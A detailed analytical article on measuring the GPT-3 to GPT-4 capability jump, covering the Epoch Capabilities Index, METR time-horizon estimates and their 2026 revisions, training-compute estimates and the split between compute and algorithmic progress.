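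Ho and colleagues also checked how often their method raises a false alarm. When they generated artificial scores with no acceleration, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend it for flagging possible accelerations for further study. In the real data, the later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of their threshold of a doubling.

Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The first, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. The method may explain this gap because its two trend lines have to meet, so a sudden jump in September can appear as a bend some months earlier.

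A later analysis by Epoch AI avoids this problem by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The record for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, while the record for other models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. GPT-4 is about three points above the start of the slower line, which reaches GPT-4's score six months later. So GPT-4 is ahead of the trend here too, although Epoch AI fitted this line only to GPT-4 and the record holders that followed it.

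### What one number leaves out

The method assumes that a single capability explains a model's scores on every kind of task. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, but the method works reasonably well on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, where its predictions explain about 71% of the variation on average. It tends to underestimate Anthropic's models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and overestimate them on GeoBench, which uses images. In 2025, Burnham found that two numbers explain most of the variation between models. One is close to general capability, and he called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

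GPT-4's gains were similarly uneven. It improved greatly on the bar exam and a biology olympiad, and not at all on several essay exams. The 7.2-point gain averages over differences like these, so it depends on which tests are included. Ho and colleagues note that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much, even though the models had answered the same questions.

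Faults in the underlying benchmarks also affect the index, including any leaked questions and differences in prompting. When a model has several results on the same benchmark, Ho and colleagues use the best one. The index doesn't account for speed or price, and the benchmarks measure little of the gain in helpfulness that came with ChatGPT.

Adding more dimensions is one possible remedy. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, uses four and also includes human results. It calls putting humans and AI systems on a single axis "quite objectionable". The same concern applies, less strongly, to models from different years. Models from 2021 and 2023 can be good at different tasks, but a single score shows only which is better overall.

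The ECI leaves out everything except language models, which is its most important omission for a comparison with the years before GPT-4. AlphaFold 2, Imagen and Whisper have no score because they can't be run on its benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that even a specialised language system may score low despite being very good at its own task. A system with results on fewer than four benchmarks gets no score. The index therefore measures the kind of progress GPT-4 was best at and leaves out the fields in which GPT-4 changed little.

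## Measured by the length of tasks, how large was the step?

ECI units have no meaning outside the scale, so a score doesn't show what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures capability in minutes. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. On METR's 2025 estimates, the horizon rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, about ninefold in a year. In 2026 METR cut GPT-4's figure by a third, enough to change how the step to GPT-4 compares with the step to GPT-5.

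### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 single steps of software work that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. One 3-second task is to pick out the shell script from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. The second collection, HCAST, has 97 tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and the third, RE-Bench, has seven machine learning problems of eight hours each. One eight-hour task is to take a program that tests trading strategies and make it run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip.

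The team first timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of 10 and 40 minutes give a length of 20 minutes. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, using a program that let it run commands and see the results. For each model, the researchers fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, with the logarithm of a task's length *t* in place of an estimated difficulty. The chance of success *p* is

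$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. For example, if *h* is 5 minutes and the slope β is 0.86, the curve predicts success on 80% of one-minute tasks, 50% of five-minute tasks and 12% of 50-minute tasks. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one minute to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

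The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is also not the longest task a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes it that way before explaining the curve. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model may reliably complete some tasks of a given length and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was first estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

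### Ninefold in a year

The next table expresses the 2025 estimates as doublings. The values in seconds come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reprints METR's data.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doublings since the previous model | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36.3 seconds | 2.0 | 10.6 |
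| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The horizon doubled 3.9 times in the 37 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, then 3.2 times in the 12 months to GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to the frontier models of 2019 to 2025 and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days), or about 1.8 times a year. GPT-4's step was therefore nearly twice what the trend implies for 12 months, whereas on the ECI its gain over GPT-3.5 was slightly below that index's trend.

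However, GPT-3.5 was behind the fitted trend. At the fitted pace, the horizon would have doubled 5.4 times between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, one and a half more than the estimates show. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, it doubled 7.1 times in 49 months, or once every 210 days, almost exactly the fitted pace. On this reading, GPT-4 brought the field back to the trend after three slow years and did not put it ahead. But both the slow growth before GPT-3.5 and the fast growth in the year after it depend on that model's estimated horizon.

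### How solid is the estimate for GPT-3.5?

Kwa and colleagues did not test the original GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because OpenAI no longer offered them. They tested the closest available models, which OpenAI advertised as equally good, and used the original models' release dates. If the original GPT-3.5 had half the horizon of its substitute, there would be 2.9 doublings before it and 4.2 after it, instead of 3.9 and 3.2. With twice the horizon, the figures would be 4.9 and 2.2. Even then, GPT-4's step would be larger than the 1.8 doublings expected in a year.

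The tasks are a more serious problem. The estimates for the models before GPT-4 rest mainly on the 66 short tasks, none of which takes longer than 30 seconds, while the HCAST tasks start at a minute. GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls in the gap. Kwa and colleagues also report a jump in success rates between the two collections, which is understandable because the short tasks are single steps, and a model can sometimes guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. Longer tasks can require it to choose tools, run commands and recover from errors. A model that does well on the short tasks and badly on the long ones will get a horizon near the gap, but the data can't show exactly where. Part of the ninefold gain may therefore come from moving between two kinds of task.

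The researchers checked their overall trend by leaving out the short tasks and using only models from 2023 to 2025. The trend from this smaller set, when extended backwards, agreed with the one since 2019. This supports their estimate of the long-run pace, but it can't confirm GPT-3.5's position, which depends on the short tasks.

The uncertainty is also large for GPT-4 itself, whose 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, a range of two doublings. A LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, objects that this interval overlaps substantially with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an obviously stronger model from June 2024. The post argues that if the measurements can't separate those two models, they can't show trends over short periods.

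Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI models, so a set that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. This argument works best for models with similar abilities. An easy set of minute-long tasks would raise GPT-4's estimated horizon but barely change GPT-3's, because GPT-3 fails most of them anyway. Kwa wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

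### The order reverses

In January 2026, METR published new estimates for 14 models. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer more than doubled. The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | 2025 estimate | January 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
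| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| GPT-5 | about 137 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new set of tasks and to random variation between runs. It also switched testing software, but that can't explain the lower score for the March version of GPT-4, which it ran on the old software. METR considers the new set an improvement, though it thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The large change for GPT-5 is less surprising given how few tasks its first estimate depended on. In December 2025, LessWrong user shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

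With the 2025 estimate for GPT-3.5, the revision reduces the step to GPT-4 from 3.2 doublings to 2.5, still well above the 1.8 expected in a year. The revision affects the comparison with GPT-5 more. Epoch AI's reported gains of 36-fold for the step to GPT-4 and 25-fold for the step to GPT-5 are based on the old estimates.

| Estimates used | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 estimates throughout | 36-fold | 25-fold |
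| New estimate for GPT-5 only | 36-fold | 40-fold |
| New estimate for GPT-4 only | 24-fold | 39-fold |
| New estimates for both | 24-fold | 61-fold |

Either revision alone is enough to make GPT-5's step the larger one. Lowering GPT-4's horizon both shrinks the step to GPT-4 and enlarges the step after it.

The last row mixes two sets of tasks, since METR kept the old estimate for GPT-3. Testing GPT-3 again would have required major changes to the program through which models use tools. If GPT-3's horizon had fallen by 35%, as GPT-4's did, the first factor would be 36 again, still well below 61. To restore the old order, GPT-3's horizon would have to fall by more than 60%, to below 3.4 seconds. That seems unlikely, because all the added tasks are from HCAST and GPT-3's horizon depends mainly on the short tasks.

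The reversal is more likely than not, but the intervals leave room for doubt. With GPT-5 at 214 minutes and GPT-3 at 8.9 seconds, the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be equal if GPT-4's horizon were 5.6 minutes, and GPT-4's new interval extends to 6.9 minutes.

GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4. On the old estimates, the horizon doubled every 6.5 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second, so the step to GPT-4 was larger but slightly slower. On the new estimates, the horizon doubled every 7.3 months in the first period and every 4.9 months in the second.

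### A correction in March 2026

METR changed its estimates again on 3 March, about five weeks later. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the curve fitting had included a penalty on steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. The penalty raised the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to lower it for weak ones. Removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

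Even after this correction, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Reducing GPT-5's horizon by the full 20% would leave it at 171 minutes, still 49 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. For the two steps to be equal, GPT-4's horizon would then have to rise by more than 40%, to about five minutes. Applying the same correction to GPT-3 would probably raise its horizon, which would make the step to GPT-4 smaller.

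METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. This noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before late 2025, so it matters less for GPT-4 and GPT-5 than for later models.

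### A flat year, then a faster pace

The new estimates also remove an apparent improvement after GPT-4's release. The 2025 estimates gave the November 2023 version a horizon more than 50% longer than the March version's. The two are now practically equal at three to four minutes, and Claude 3 Opus and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo fall in the same range. The ECI shows a similar pause over that year.

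METR finds a much faster rise from 2024, with task length doubling every 89 days on the new tasks and every 109 days on the old ones. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 works out at one doubling every 115 days on the old estimate and every 144 days on the new. That is faster than either of the earlier steps between GPT models, but slower than the average since 2024. The ECI, which uses different tests, also shows progress speeding up in 2024.

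### Is every doubling equally hard?

Comparing factors assumes that a tenfold increase in task length means the same anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then allowed the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to be nonlinear instead of assuming it was linear.

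They found that a task's difficulty for a model rises with the time it takes people in close to a straight line, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the line is nearly flat. A 20-minute task there is hardly more difficult for a model than a four-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

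GPT-4's horizon is in this flat stretch under either of METR's estimates. A small change in ability or in the choice of tasks can move the horizon a lot there, which may help explain why the figures for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR's curve has no bend, and it fits worst for models of GPT-4's generation. Nguyen and Fithian's alternative substantially changes the estimates for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's intervals.

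Most of GPT-5's 61-fold gain may still be real, even though more than half of its 5.9 doublings lie between 3.5 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons for the frontier models. METR's straight-line method uses a model's results on tasks of every length, so it measures something close to overall ability and expresses it in minutes.

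The ratios are therefore more reliable than the minutes. A doubling in METR's figures seems to represent a fairly constant gain in ability, so 24-fold and 61-fold can reasonably be compared as gains in ability on these tasks. The claim that GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks half the time but not 15-minute ones is less reliable, because those tasks were about equally hard for it.

### Do software tasks stand for capability in general?

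METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while GPT-4's best-known results were in law, biology and other exam subjects. A bar exam takes people two days, but it consists of many shorter tasks, so GPT-4's result doesn't give it a two-day horizon in law. METR treats 1,000 independent one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, the exam's multiple-choice half is 200 tasks of about two minutes each. GPT-4 did worse on the written half, which has the longer tasks.

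Software tasks also reveal weaknesses that an exam can't. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by the November 2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 it kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in eight it gave up too early. Only six failures came from mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic. A model has little opportunity to get stuck on a multiple-choice exam, because it answers each question and moves on. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, repeated failed actions in only two of 32 failures, an improvement that exam scores would hardly show.

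In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, though often with less reliable data. Horizons grew exponentially in these fields too, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes is therefore specific to software and shouldn't be applied to, say, translation, though growth rates may carry over better.

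The method hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time poorly predicted whether models succeeded at understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and others that found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty, the point where a fitted curve crosses 50% isn't a useful measure of ability, however many tasks researchers add.

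Even within software, the horizon depends on whose completion times are used to measure task length. When METR tested real issues from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Models improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, so the growth in horizons is again easier to defend than the number of minutes for any one model.

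## How much of the gain came from more computing power, and how much from better methods?

OpenAI probably used nearly 70 times as much computing to train GPT-4 as it had used for GPT-3. Better methods also made each unit of computing perhaps ten times as effective. On those figures, computing power accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI published neither figure, and outside estimates of the gain from methods vary enormously.

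### Training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4

For a standard transformer, training compute *C* is approximately

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the factor of six. Running the network forwards takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

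GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$$

A forum post called *GPT-4 Predictions* quotes almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, from Epoch AI's database.

The figure for GPT-2 is less certain. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, estimates from file sizes that GPT-2's training text contained 28 billion tokens. Training GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters on one pass through that text takes 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If OpenAI went through the text eight times, the total was about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

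The formula is no help with GPT-4, because OpenAI withheld its size and the details of its training data. The alternative is to multiply chip time by chip speed. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data to put GPT-4's training at 57 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training, and large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the maximum. At 33%, the total is

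$$(5.7 \times 10^{7}) \times 3600 \times (3.12 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.33 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{25}$$

This matches the figure in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. If the run lasted three months, it kept about 26,000 chips busy.

The chip time comes from secondhand reports, however. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of its least certain category, in which the 90% interval runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate. Taken literally, that range means GPT-4 used between twice and 2,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. The extremes are hard to believe, since the upper one exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, a much later model from xAI. The start-up Inflection reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute for its Inflection-2.5 model. If Inflection-2.5 took at least the 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP published for its predecessor, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵. But Inflection may also have based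 its percentage on an outside estimate.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Multiple of the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ for each pass through its text | known size, estimated amount of text | |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | known size and amount of text | about 1,250 (one pass) or 155 (eight passes) |
| GPT-4 | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | secondhand reports of chips and time | about 67 |

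The step to GPT-4 therefore used the smaller multiple of compute. The two steps would be equal only if OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text about 19 times. The step to GPT-4 was still close to the field's usual pace. Compute grew 67-fold in the 34 months between releases, which is one doubling every 5.6 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found training compute had doubled roughly every six months since the start of deep learning.

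### Chinchilla and the balance between size and text

Here, a better method is one that reaches the same capability with less training compute. A developer whose new method halves the compute needed can use half as much, or use the same amount as before to train a model that would previously have needed twice as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on the exam questions of MMLU.

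DeepMind's Chinchilla is the best-documented improvement in method between GPT-3 and GPT-4. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and others at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in budget into model size, which became the standard approach. GPT-3 was accordingly trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. A budget 100 times larger should go on a model ten times the size, trained on ten times as much text.

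Their formula for the loss *L*, the error in predicting the next token, shows why balance matters:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the training text grows. In a very large model trained on little text, the second term is small, so adding parameters hardly helps, and the shortage of text causes most of the remaining error.

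DeepMind tested the rule by comparing a new model, Chinchilla, with its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion. By the formula above, they used similar amounts of computing power, 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. It is also seven points ahead on the ECI, about the same as GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, though these early scores are very uncertain.

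Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, the computing power used to train GPT-3 would have been enough to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By this standard, GPT-3 was more than three times as large as it should have been for the computing power used.

Ho and colleagues calculate that the new rule reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. The two rules give similar results at small scales, which helps explain why the mistake persisted. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that later researchers traced the earlier advice to several causes, including small test models and a parameter count that omitted some parameters.

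It isn't known whether OpenAI used the rule for GPT-4. DeepMind published it in March 2022 and GPT-4 finished training that August, so a three-month run would have begun around May. OpenAI had little time to react, but it could have found a similar rule itself.

### How fast did methods improve?

Chinchilla's rule is a single improvement. To estimate the combined effect of all of them, Ho and colleagues collected published results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They let the effective number of parameters and tokens in the loss formula above grow each year, and found the growth rates that best matched the results. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

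Their method assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly distort the result. Anson Ho, a lead author of the study, agreed in his review for Epoch AI that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Based on updated data, the review also gives a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

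In 2025, Ho and colleagues made a new estimate using the capability scale behind the ECI. They needed to know how much compute alone improves a model, so they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models within a family differ in size but share the same training recipe. For frontier models, the researchers then subtracted the improvement expected from extra compute and attributed the rest to methods. If *k* is the gain in capability for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and Δ*b* is the yearly gain that compute doesn't explain, the yearly saving is

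$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta b}{k}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6$$

The result is sensitive to *k*, which comes from only four models per family. The first two LLaMA families give gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year.

The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against being reassured when estimates agree. It lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months and argues that they measure different things. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one.

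### A few inventions, and better text

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether researchers found improvements at a steady pace, as a yearly rate suggests. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, cut it 7.9-fold at this small scale, less than the 21.7-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give.

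The benefit of switching from the LSTM to the transformer, by contrast, grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla's rule accounted for 88% of that gain.

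The extrapolation is very long, since the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the transformer's advantage at large scale depends heavily on the exact slopes of two fitted lines. But the result affects how the yearly rates apply to GPT-4. GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were already transformers, so the biggest invention on the list was in place before the comparison starts. A rate averaged over 2012 to 2023 includes the gain from that invention, and may overstate how much new methods contributed to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

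Apart from the transformer, the estimate includes a factor of 3.7 for Chinchilla's rule and 2.6 for all other improvements, which multiply to about ten. Some of those other improvements were probably already in GPT-3. But the benefit of Chinchilla's rule grows with scale, and GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as the model in this calculation.

The calculation also leaves out better training text, which may be the larger part. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on many combinations of public recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Using both gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is also well short of the product of the two separate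 gains. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too.

Some of the gains before 2023 came from the choice of training text, including much of Minerva's improvement over PaLM in competition mathematics. OpenAI hasn't described how it selected GPT-4's training text, so nobody outside the company can say whether the selection made a similar difference.

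### What training after pretraining contributed

These estimates mostly concern pretraining. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study excludes both later training and techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. For GPT-4, the main step after pretraining was fine-tuning based on human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF seems to have added almost nothing to GPT-4's exam knowledge. The model did equally well on the exams' multiple-choice questions before and after RLHF, and OpenAI concluded that the abilities behind the exam results came mainly from pretraining. RLHF also had no effect on the seven benchmark scores, which come from the base model.

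This makes sense because multiple-choice questions hardly test how a model responds to requests, and *Inverse Scaling* reports that this kind of fine-tuning used a small fraction of the total compute for earlier models.

Training with human feedback (RLHF) made more difference on tests that partly measured how a model answered, such as whether it followed instructions or avoided repeating popular misconceptions. But RLHF alone can't explain why people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, since both models were trained with it.

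On some tasks, prompting techniques can improve results as much as a large increase in training compute. A 2023 analysis by Davidson and others, which Epoch AI cites, estimated that individual improvements made after pretraining usually had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. OpenAI listed chain-of-thought prompting for GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but not for GPT-3.5's, so part of GPT-4's gain on that test may come from prompting.

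### Dividing up the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Gains from compute and methods multiply, so we can compare them by counting doublings. A 67-fold increase in compute is 6.1 doublings. If better methods halve the required compute every eight months, they add 3.4 doublings over the 27 months between OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 and the end of GPT-4's training. Computing power then accounts for 6.1 of 9.4 doublings, or 64%.

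The next table repeats the calculation with the other yearly rates, keeping GPT-4's compute at the central estimate.

| Estimate of the gain from methods | Gain per year | Gain over 27 months | Share of the step due to computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 2.8-fold | 81% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 10-fold (4 to 42) | 64% (53% to 76%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 56-fold (1 to 6,600) | 51% (32% to 100%) |

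The wider interval in Epoch AI's review gives a range of 31% to 82% for the 2024 estimate. The 2025 rate may also be too high for this period, because it is based mainly on models released after GPT-4, and Ho thinks progress in methods may have sped up since then.

The uncertainty about GPT-4's compute matters less unless the estimate is very far off. If the true figure is one-third or three times the estimate, the 64% becomes 57% or 69%, respectively. The range widens to between 25% and 77% only if the estimate is off by the full factor of 31.

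The capability scale allows a rough check without a yearly rate. Judging by the LLaMA families, 67 times as much compute should raise a model's ECI score by about 17 points. GPT-4 scored 21 points higher than InstructGPT, the closest substitute for GPT-3 in the index, so computing power would account for about 80% of the gain. Calculating the effect of compute from each family separately gives shares from 57% to 94%. These shares are probably too high, because InstructGPT likely scores higher than GPT-3 would, which would make the real gap wider.

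By most of these estimates, computing power accounts for at least half of the gain, and about two-thirds is a reasonable central guess for exam-style knowledge. The share is lower for tasks on which prompting or RLHF helped. If those improvements were worth a factor of 5 to 30, the 64% estimate falls to between 52% and 42%.

A more basic problem with any such split is that computing power and methods depend on each other. Patel and Han argue that many improvements to models are valuable mainly because they make larger training runs possible. As runs grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or become impossibly slow. OpenAI spent two years rebuilding its training system before GPT-4. If GPT-3's methods would have failed with 67 times the compute, the rebuilding deserves some credit for gains that the calculation assigns to computing power. Researchers also need compute to find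 better methods. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* points out that training compute includes only a model's final run, not the experiments that precede it.

By the same arithmetic, methods played a smaller role in the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The two models were released 15 months apart. At one doubling every eight months, better methods would have contributed 1.9 doublings in that time, compared with 7 to 10 from computing power, which puts computing power's share at about 80% to 85%. Ho and colleagues reached a higher figure with a different calculation, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They attributed about 93% of the improvement in predicting text between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3 to larger models and more data, and 7% to better methods.

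## Could the leap have been predicted, and did anyone predict it?

If computing power accounts for most of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a developer that knows how much it is about to use should be able to predict part of the result. OpenAI did this with some success for two narrow measures. Forecasters outside the company also had to guess how much compute OpenAI would use, what methods it would use, and when it would release the model. Their forecasts from 2021 were much too low even for mid-2022, before GPT-4 existed. By July 2022, though, some of them expected roughly the MMLU score that GPT-4 later got.

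### OpenAI's predictions from smaller models

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its loss on a text is the average over all the tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. At 25% the loss is 1.39, and at 100% it is 0.

Earlier research had found that loss falls smoothly as training compute *C* grows. OpenAI used the formula

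$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here *c* is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent *b* is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model has a loss of 2.0, *c* is 1.0, and each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the rest. After four tenfold increases, the rest falls from 1.0 to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the predicted loss is 1.41.

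OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained the same way as GPT-4 but with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, the largest of these models used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and reports that the final loss matched it closely. Such a prediction is mainly useful for checking the training run. A developer can't afford to train a model of this size several times to find the best settings, so it needs to know early what loss to expect if training is going well.

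The other prediction concerned HumanEval, the set of 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI found that, averaged over a set of problems *P*, the logarithm of the pass rate approximately follows

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))\big] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where α and *k* are positive constants. The next table uses invented numbers in which the left-hand side falls by 40% with each tenfold increase in compute.

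| Compute (largest model = 1) | Average of −ln(pass rate) | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1/100 | 2.76 | 6% |
| 1/10 | 1.66 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 37% |

The smallest model solves almost no problems when given one attempt at each. Giving it many attempts makes its low success rate measurable, and taking the logarithm of that rate makes it usable for extrapolation. OpenAI extrapolated this way from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

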